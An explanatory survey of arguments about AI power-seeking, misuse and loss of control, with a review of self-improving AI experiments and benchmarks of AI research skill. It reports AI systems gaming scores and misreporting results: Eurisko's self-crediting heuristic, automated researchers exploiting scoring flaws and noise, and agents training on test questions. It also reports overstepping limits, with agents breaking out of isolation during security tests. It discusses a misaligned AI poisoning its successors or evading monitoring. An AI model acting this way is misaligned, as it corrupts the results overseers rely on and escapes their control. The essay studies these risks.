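The theorem also assumes an agent that fully understands its world and acts optimally, whereas real systems observe only part of their surroundings and rarely find the best plan. It covers the agent's own options but not the effects on anyone else. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They acknowledge that designers do not choose rewards at random, but add that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

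Alexander Turner, the lead author, later became more critical of the paper. Writing online as TurnTrout, he calls its focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about AI alignment. He also considers it a serious mistake that the paper treats reward as a trained agent's goal. Reward is a signal that adjusts the agent during training, and the agent may end up with a different goal. According to a footnote in the revised paper, reward functions describe a trained agent's goals fairly well in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, and badly in others.

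Turner still defends a broader result from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, written with Tadepalli, which drops the assumption of optimal behaviour. It requires that changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices, which is true even of some agents that settle for a good enough outcome. If more of the possible outcomes require the agent to stay in operation than not, more of its possible goals lead it to do so. This version is more likely to apply to real systems, but it still counts possible goals, and training does not select goals at random.

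### From useful to pursued

Something can be useful without being worth the trouble. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, yet few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt demands too much and usually fails. Similarly, an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk quickly would be irrational to stop and develop new technology first.

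Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. In the example with the doors, the agent is more likely to prefer staying on only because it can choose again later. If a lottery picked one of the three end states behind the second door instead, the agent would have to compare shutdown with the average of those three. It would choose shutdown when shutdown's reward is 4 or 3 and stay on when that reward is 2 or 1, so the odds would be even.

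Gallow finds three biases. An agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or bring more choices later. The biases can be small. In one illustration with three acts, the chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. The biases can also conflict, since an act that opens up many later choices usually makes the future less predictable. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or greater intelligence, and concludes that the thesis gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

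One reply is that we should compare all plans that include gaining resources with all plans that don't, rather than comparing two individual plans, to see which group is more likely to contain the best one. The answer depends on how many plans of each kind exist and how much the resources help, so random desires alone don't determine it.

Thorstad argues that even if AI systems pursue power, catastrophe follows only if they pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few rob banks and fewer still seek to rule the world, because they also care about other things. Thorstad argues that the theorem does not show that AI systems would pursue power that far. An agent that seeks power in Turner's sense puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and those goals might include helping people or saving whales.

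Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how the options are described. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states, in which the agent could count sheep forever. With ten such states against the three end states behind the second door, random preferences would favour harmless idleness ten times in thirteen. If this worked on real systems, the danger would be easy to remove. If a sophisticated agent would instead see the ten states as equivalent, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. This objection seriously weakens any attempt to derive a probability from the theorem, but it weakens less the informal point that a system with a strong unfinished goal has a reason to avoid interruption.

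The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was far from the best available, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. Thorstad argues that broad training makes such crude misunderstandings less likely, and that most known cases of misgeneralisation involve very simple systems.

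However, a system's good answers in conversation are limited evidence that it will behave well, because it can understand a rule and still break it when training has rewarded results. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security tests that were supposed to keep them isolated. Such behaviour weakens the case that a system that understands morality will reliably act on it, though it is far from an attempt to disempower humanity.

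*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that intelligence does not bring a desire for control, because the human drive to dominate comes from evolution and machines have no such history. Turner's theorem directly counters this argument, since it derives a tendency to avoid shutdown without assuming any drive. But LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence alone does not supply a motive. Much depends on which aims people build or train into machines, and people who want to dominate others can supply the motive themselves.

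In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes misalignment seriously but thinks pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He says the argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one coherent goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find models far more psychologically complex. Critics answer that competition will favour systems that pursue goals effectively, so somebody will build them even if current models are different. Both claims can be true, because an incentive to seek power may exist without being the strongest influence on a system's behaviour.

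Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the idea predicts much. It is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options would bring it more power without knowing its goals. The idea is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It may therefore be a better guide to the most dangerous systems than to the weak ones that researchers can study safely.

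### People who use AI to escape checks on their power

Turner wrote in 2024 that most of his remaining concern was about misuse. An AI that does exactly what its controllers want offers no protection if they want to do harm. Better alignment could even increase this danger, because an obedient system would carry out illegitimate orders that a soldier or an official might refuse.

Rulers have always needed officials to administer the state, soldiers to enforce orders and workers to produce wealth, and each group can refuse to cooperate. Chan and colleagues argue that automating key state functions could reduce the human support anyone needs to seize or keep power. Secret or privileged access to a frontier model might also help a small group target persuasion at important decision-makers. The same concern applies to companies and governments, because the checks within and between them work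 only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else.

The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage. Even a large lead is decisive only if its holder can turn better AI into control over territory, weapons, money or institutions before others can respond, and can withstand their response. A state could have far better software than its rivals and still be unable to stop their nuclear missiles. The holder could be a state, a company, a small group within either, or a misaligned AI, so the idea is also part of the argument about misalignment.

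Feedback in AI research could widen a modest lead. In the earlier year-and-a-half calculation, nine doublings of software efficiency take about 17 months after full automation. If a rival follows the same path 4.5 months behind, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the rival's when the rival starts. Progress then speeds up, so by the time the leader completes its ninth doubling, the rival is still 4.5 months behind but has completed only about four doublings, and the leader's software is about 30 times as efficient.

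That example has all the uncertainties of the original calculation, and it also assumes that the rival cannot copy or steal the leader's advances. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of technology could preserve checks on power, and that better AI could make the world more stable in fields where defence has the advantage. A thirtyfold lead in software efficiency would also not necessarily produce a thirtyfold lead in military capability. But even a lead that never becomes decisive can cause harm, because rivals who expect it to become decisive might threaten or attack first.

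### Change that outruns society

The speed of AI progress can also cause harm by itself. If progress became ten times faster, then in the two years a law might take to draft and pass, AI would advance as much as it now does in twenty. Dangerous uses might spread before anyone had worked out how to prevent them, and workers might lose their jobs before governments had new policies to support them.

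The danger depends on whether protective measures can speed up too. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people must manufacture vaccines and give them to one recipient at a time. In cyber security, attack and defence are both largely digital, so AI defenders might keep pace with AI attackers. The order of discoveries also matters, because a model that can help with biological weapons is more dangerous if it arrives before good safeguards against misuse.

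Physical delays also slow harmful uses of AI. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could hold back new technologies even if AI designed them overnight. AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics or cyber operations, long before it was superhuman in general, which would give society some warning. It could also speed up safety research. These are good reasons to doubt that faster AI progress would bring equally fast change everywhere, but they are less reassuring where an attack is quick and the defence depends on factories and clinics.

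Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The first term stands for the capabilities of AI at time t, and the second for the ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand AI systems, limit them and intervene. Neither has an agreed unit, so the equation helps organise the question, but nobody can calculate its answer. The gap may be safe even while it grows, if the margin was large to begin with, or already dangerous even if it stays constant.

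People might lose control in this sense without any sudden disaster. They could hand over one decision after another because AI makes each one better or more cheaply, until institutions no longer work without it. Delegation alone would not permanently disempower people as long as they could realistically take the decisions back. They would lose that option if they no longer had the skills, the authority or a working alternative.

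### What the four skills add

A motive to cause harm is not enough without the ability, and each of the four skills weakens a different human safeguard.

Superhuman programming by AI would make software harder for people to inspect. People can check code for errors and hidden functions only if they can follow it and have time to read it. A misaligned system might exploit these limits, but even an aligned one could produce more code than its users could examine, leaving mistakes in software that society depends on. Other AI systems could check the code, but people would then have to trust those systems. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem.

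AI that is highly skilled at research could leave society less time to respond to a new technology, because the technology can spread before outside experts have studied it. It could also weaken scientific scrutiny if only the company or state that made a discovery can understand and test it. When AI applies this skill to improving AI, its skills in programming, strategy and cyber security improve too.

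Superhuman strategic planning would weaken safeguards that rely on people anticipating an opponent. Courts, rival parties and competing states can resist an attempt to take power if they recognise it early enough, but a superhuman strategist might divide a harmful plan into steps that each look reasonable. It might also recognise when people are testing it. Planning matters a great deal to the argument because an AI with programming and cyber skills but without good long-range planning might cause serious damage, yet would probably not hold on to power against organised resistance.

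Companies restrict which computers an AI system can reach and record what it does. A system skilled enough at hacking to defeat these controls might keep running where its developers could not stop it. People could use the same skill to disable a rival's infrastructure or expose its secrets, but defenders can also use it to find and repair weaknesses before they are exploited.

Skills in strategy and cyber security are more dangerous together, because a good plan and access to computers are each of little use without the other. Even with both, a system would still need machines, or people willing to act for it, to control anything outside a computer.

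### How self-improvement makes matters worse

Automated AI research would add to these dangers even if it never led to an intelligence explosion. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people see how the company builds each new system. Staff have fewer chances to notice problems, and eventually lose the practice they need to recognise and fix them. The number of AI workers would also make oversight harder. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's current compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies employ thousands of people, so each member of staff would have to oversee hundreds of AI researchers or more.

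A system that does AI research may write its successors' training code, produce their data, score their answers and help decide whether they are safe. Errors in its aims could then pass to those successors by accident. A misaligned system might also pass on its aims deliberately, which Chan and colleagues call "poisoning" the development of successors. In either case, the aims could persist after people retire the original system.

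The argument that an AI would deliberately shape its successors assumes that it wants its goals to outlive it. The bias towards preserving desires that Gallow describes gives this assumption some support. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a rational AI might have less reason to resist correction or to shape its successors. It could still influence them by accident, since that requires no motive.

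A misaligned AI would also face an alignment problem in building a successor. If human developers cannot reliably give a system the aims they intend, the AI may not be able to either, so it might hesitate to build a more capable system whose aims could differ from its own. This is weak protection for people, however, because the AI might solve the problem, fail to notice it, or expect people to replace it anyway.

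Self-improvement speeds up the other two routes. It can widen the lead of whoever has the best research system, and it leaves everyone else less time to adapt. Developers can respond by slowing self-improvement down and using AI to improve oversight, but a company or state that fears falling behind has an incentive to do neither.

### What argument alone can establish

Joe Carlsmith's well-known version of the case for power-seeking AI, which Thorstad uses, has six premises:

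1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity is completely disempowered.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith treats each premise as conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If each of the six premises had a probability of 90%, the conclusion would have a probability of about 53%. At 50% each, it would be under 2%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how moderate disagreements about each premise can lead to very different conclusions. Someone who grants the first two premises, because companies are already investing heavily in capable agents, has only four left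 to multiply. The conclusion would then have a probability of about 66% if each remaining premise were 90% likely, and about 6% if each were 50% likely.

Reasoning can narrow some of this disagreement. It shows that an AI need not be hostile to cause a catastrophe, that an intelligent system would not necessarily share human values, and that an action's usefulness to an agent is weak evidence that the agent will take it. But theorems about random goals cannot show which goals a particular training process produces, or how far a system will go to achieve them. Philosophy also cannot establish whether a company would notice the problem, whether a rival would catch up, or whether defenders would have enough time. Gallow concludes that the dangers of AI, like most others, are hard to identify by reasoning alone and call for careful empirical work.

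## Experiments with systems that improve themselves

Programmers have tried to build self-improving AI since the 1970s. In each of the best-known experiments, people still controlled part of the process, such as the goal, the scoring method or the underlying model. The part left to the machine has grown from a set of rules of thumb to most of an AI research agent's code.

Gains are recursive only if the improved system is also better at making the next improvement, so a rising score alone does not prove recursive gain. AlphaZero's self-play, for example, made it better at chess but not at designing learning programs. Few experiments test for recursive gain directly, by giving the old and new versions the same starting system and the same budget, asking each to improve that system, and comparing the results.

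### Eurisko and its rules of thumb

Eurisko was a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that searched for useful ideas by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, it grew out of the limits of Lenat's earlier program, AM. Starting from set theory, AM rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers, but after about 200 discoveries its share of good ideas fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit the new subjects AM had reached. Eurisko therefore stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so that it could use heuristics to revise heuristics.

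Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* (1983) that he entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a sensible starting fleet of about twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and won the American championship in 1981.

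Eurisko won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only about a week before the tournament, which would have been too little time in the first year. Some lessons from 1981 still applied, such as a preference for designs that are nearly but not quite extreme. This suggests that earlier discoveries sped up later ones, though only a comparison run without those lessons could show by how much.

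Lenat also did much of the work. He checked the results after about every twelve hours of computing, deleted bad heuristics and rewarded good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. Eurisko could in principle also edit its own control code, but Lenat reports that this "has always resulted in bugs". In elementary mathematics, Eurisko produced 11 valuable new heuristics in 500 hours of running, but no powerful ones specific to the subject.

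Even Eurisko's ability to revise its heuristics depended on Lenat's design. When he wrote heuristics as ordinary code, small random edits almost always made them useless, so he built a language in which small edits usually made sense. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) counts this close link between form and meaning among Eurisko's main lessons. He also notes that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

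Eurisko gave each concept a "worth" and used it to decide what to pursue. Johnson reports that the worth of one new heuristic kept rising during a run, although the heuristic did nothing useful. It looked for the concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator. The program could edit the records that determined credit, so falsifying them could raise a heuristic's worth just as making a discovery could.

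### An agent that rewrites its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls the need for proof impractical. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

The experiment began with a deliberately simple coding agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, an agent analyses its results on a programming benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins an archive. Any agent in the archive can be the parent of a later version, but the procedure favours agents with high scores and few offspring. The archive keeps a bad change from ending the search, and the series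 of versions that led to the best agent included two drops in performance.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which tests changes to existing Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had built more precise editing tools and begun making several attempts and picking the best. All these gains came from changes to the "harness", the code around the model. The model's parameters never changed, nor did the benchmarks or the procedure for choosing parent agents, both of which were set by people. The new harness also raised the SWE-bench score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the search, from 19% to 59.5%.

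Zhang and colleagues also tested for recursive gain by running a comparison in which the original agent made every modification, even as the agents it was modifying improved. That run progressed quickly at first but soon slowed, and the self-improving version finished ahead on both benchmarks. The better coding agents were therefore also better at improving coding agents, which is the clearest evidence of recursive gain in any of these experiments. But the starting agent was so simple that it had a lot of room to improve. The self-improving run took about two weeks, and the resulting agent still fell short of the best closed-source agents.

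Other systems have pursued recursive self-improvement more directly. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as able to edit the procedure that makes their modifications. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This measure is closer to recursive gain than an agent's own test score, because an agent that is a mediocre programmer may still have excellent successors.

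### Faster training for the next model

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves programs people give it. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the most promising versions go into the prompts for the next round. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% by making a matrix multiplication routine 23% faster. Optimising such a routine used to take experts weeks, and now takes days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

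Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so they helped to train their own successors, but the contribution was small. In the year-and-a-half calculation by Chan and colleagues, training efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, and at that pace a 1% saving equals about two days of progress. Further gains from this routine are also limited. Because making it 23% faster saved only 1% of training time, it took up about 5% of the total, so even an instantaneous version would save no more than that.

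A faster routine reduces the compute needed to train the same model, but doesn't make the model better at designing routines. The gain feeds back into AlphaEvolve only if people use the saved compute to train a stronger model or run more experiments. People also choose the problem, and they typically supply the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and refining their goals before it produced valid solutions.

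### AI systems that carry out research

The AI Scientist, which appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, handles more of the research process. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a single pipeline for ideas, experiments, writing and review. One of its papers passed peer review for a workshop, a smaller meeting often held alongside a conference. This shows that the system can produce an acceptable piece of research, but writing the paper did not improve its ability to do research.

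Peer review would also be a risky way to score a self-improving system. Srikanth and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers rated ideas from language models as more novel than those of human experts, but the advantage shrank once people carried out the ideas. Other studies found that automated research systems tend to report success too early. A system rewarded for good reviews could therefore get better at writing convincing papers without getting better at research.

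Anthropic gave its automated safety researchers a problem with a numerical score. The task was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(result − weak model's score) ÷ (best possible result − weak model's score)

If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could score 80% after training on correct answers, recovering 0.23 of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and recovering 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

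Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and recovered 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The researchers chose the problem, the data, the scoring and the two small models, and gave each agent a different, vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents settled on similar ideas but still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans.

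The comparison shows what agents can do with a well-defined problem, but it was uneven because the humans tuned known methods, while the agents could try anything and submit results for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that unlimited submissions effectively made the test data part of the search.

The agents' methods worked less reliably elsewhere. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, one method improved performance by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The trial is therefore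 weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. Anthropic found and disqualified such entries. But Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

The agents ran on the same model throughout, so the experiment did not test for recursive gain. A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), came closer to a real succession of models. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated test of ten kinds of bad behaviour, compared with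 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. An AI system can thus do a useful part of the work on a stronger successor. However, the work improved the successor's behaviour on those ten measures, and nobody tested whether it also became a better researcher.

### Seven rewrites in eight days

AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, applies self-improvement to an agent that does AI research. Srikanth and colleagues describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, the research agent tries to improve code for a range of tasks, such as training a model or designing an algorithm. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The system grades each rewrite by its average result on data that the research agent cannot see, and keeps the rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. Each task has a fixed budget in dollars, so a rewrite cannot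 earn a better grade by spending more.

The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent matched or beat the staff's agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. Results on these four benchmarks did not rise steadily, however, since the version from step 47 beat the final one on two of them.

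The original agent always built on its best solution so far, so almost every attempt descended from a single draft. The final agent switches between five strategies. It also works from short summaries instead of its full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes mattered, and some may have had no effect.

The final agent also cheated less on a separate set of 38 programming tests, where a solution could look fast in isolation but bring little benefit in real use. The cheating rate fell from 55% to 32%. The staff's agent cheated on 39%, which is only three more tests than the final agent.

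Despite its name, the loop was only partly recursive. Each round started from the last accepted rewrite of the research agent's code, and the agent got better at research. But it never worked on its own code; the staff's agent did all the editing. People also chose the tasks and the grading rule, and both language models stayed the same.

### How scoring errors build up

Any test score is partly luck, and a loop that keeps the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose that all 99 of AIDE²'s rewrites had been exactly as good as the original agent, and their grades had differed only by chance. The second agent tested would have had a 1 in 2 chance of setting a record, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of "improvements" would have been

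1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The main run accepted seven rewrites, and two further runs accepted two and four. These counts alone are weak evidence of progress, because a rewrite can set a record score by luck. Many rewrites are worse than the original, which makes lucky records rarer but does not rule them out. The results on outside benchmarks are much stronger evidence, because the loop did not use those scores to select rewrites.

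A lucky score misleads people once in an ordinary experiment, but in a self-improving loop the falsely accepted version becomes the starting point for the next change. Its inflated score also becomes the standard that later versions must beat, so the loop may reject a real improvement. Scores in AIDE² can vary by chance because the research agent's search goes differently each time and the grading of its solutions can also be noisy. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single bad comparison can derail the rest of the search.

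The score of an agent that can solve half of all coding tasks will typically be off by about 6.5 percentage points on a random sample of 60 tasks, and by about 3.5 points on a sample of 200. Larger samples cost more, so Zhang and colleagues used 200 tasks only for the most promising agents. The rise from 20% to 50% is far too large to be noise, but many of the individual steps were probably too small to distinguish from it.

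Agents can also exploit noise on purpose. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance.

A flaw in the scoring is more dangerous than luck, because repeating the test does not remove it. If a shortcut raises the score, the loop will keep it and build on it, as with Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic. Hidden test data makes this harder but does not rule it out. In AIDE², one task's hidden scoring program crashed whenever a single test failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented the crash. The patch was useful, but it also shows that the agent's code could affect its own grading. Part of the higher grade may have come from the patch rather than from better research.

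University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that an agent's improvement slows or stalls once it has learned everything a fixed test can measure. A team from Cambridge, NVIDIA and Flower Labs has developed a method meant to overcome this limit. But if the test changes along with the agent, people need another way to check that a higher score still means a better agent.

### The ignition test

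Srikanth and colleagues also ran a direct comparison they call the "ignition test". They reason that self-improvement can overcome diminishing returns only if the agents it discovers are better at improving agents than the one that discovered them. They used the version from step 47 as the agent to improve. That same version did the rewriting in three runs, and the staff's agent did it in three others. After 50 steps, the average grade was 0.780 when the discovered agent did the rewriting and 0.782 when the staff's agent did.

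The discovered agent reached its final level after roughly 20 steps and the staff's agent after roughly 40, so the discovered agent may have learned faster. But results varied widely between runs, more runs would have been too expensive, and Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. Both averages also ended close to the original run's 0.778, so there may have been little left to gain on these tasks, whichever agent did the rewriting.

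The result is consistent with the recursive gain in the Darwin Gödel Machine because the two experiments used different baselines. Zhang and colleagues compared improving agents with their simple ancestor, while Srikanth and colleagues compared theirs with a strong agent that people had refined for two years. Self-improvement can apparently make a crude agent better at improving agents, but no experiment has yet shown that the gain continues beyond the best human designs. Even a clear win in the ignition test would not have shown that progress would accelerate, because acceleration also requires each gain to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next.

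## Tests of programming and AI research skill

The ignition test measured the unusual skill of improving other agents. Most tests of programming and research compare an AI's results on a set task with a skilled person's. Ordinary benchmark scores are hard to interpret without knowing the tasks, and models soon reach the top of the scale. On SWE-bench, models went from low single digits to nearly 100% in two years, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR therefore converts scores into hours of human work.

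### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data between formats took 56 minutes. One of the longest, speeding up a financial testing tool by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips, took eight hours.

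METR first times people on each task. They were professionals in software, machine learning and cyber security, with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three engineers finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the task counts as one hour, because 40 × 60 × 90 = 60³. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

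METR then fits a curve for each AI, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

ln(p ÷ (1−p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left-hand side is zero, so log₂(t) = α ÷ β. If the results for one AI give an α of 3.54 and a β of 0.6, then log₂(t) is 5.9, and the time horizon is 2^5.9, or about 60 minutes. The same curve predicts that the AI will succeed at 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

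METR also publishes horizons for 80% success. In this example the 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio for real models. Someone who needs dependable work should therefore look at a much shorter time than the 50% horizon. METR ignores the AI's own running time, so the horizon doesn't show how long the AI works.

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Within a year, METR was running short of tasks that were hard enough. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

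*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says the range is so wide because the test had few tasks left that the model couldn't solve. She counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

Longer tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

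### METR's update of November 2026

METR's latest update adds much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when they doubled every seven months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

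Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. In one, METR had them design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

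Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That rating is consistent with the staff's verdict only if the bar is lower than the quality researchers would actually use. The weakness matters because self-improvement depends on good evaluations. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so there is no doubling time for research judgement to compare with the 3.6 months.

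Some direct evidence also suggests that the recent acceleration is uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where many tasks are verifiable. It found no acceleration on a machine-learning benchmark where models had no external tools, though Epoch AI had too little early data to be confident of this. It would be a mistake to apply METR's doubling time to AI research as a whole.

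### Tests on the work of training AI

Anthropic gives each new model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

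In under a year, Claude went from slightly below the human mark to 13 times that mark. But the human mark comes from a working day at most, so it doesn't show how far an expert could get in a month. The gain also depends on how much waste the starting code contained. Experts have already optimised the code that trains frontier models, so there is much less waste to remove. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

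Faster code also doesn't shorten research by the same factor. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This shows that a better model still saves substantial time when a person directs the work, though the pilot didn't measure the benefit over working without AI.

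CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of a published paper when given the paper's code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than discovering it, because the researchers have already chosen the question and found a method that works.

In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested whether agents could carry out the later stages of training by themselves. Each agent received a small model that had been through only its initial training, and had ten hours on one high-end chip to improve the model's score on a benchmark. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own versions averaged 51.1%, though the developers had far more time and compute. On a test of calling software tools correctly, however,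 one model scored 89% when trained by an agent and 67% in its official version. These results date from early 2026, and newer agents may do much better.

Some agents in that test trained on the benchmark's own questions or submitted a model that someone else had trained. Their scores therefore needed checking for cheating, as did those of Anthropic's automated safety researchers.

### When a high score is not useful work

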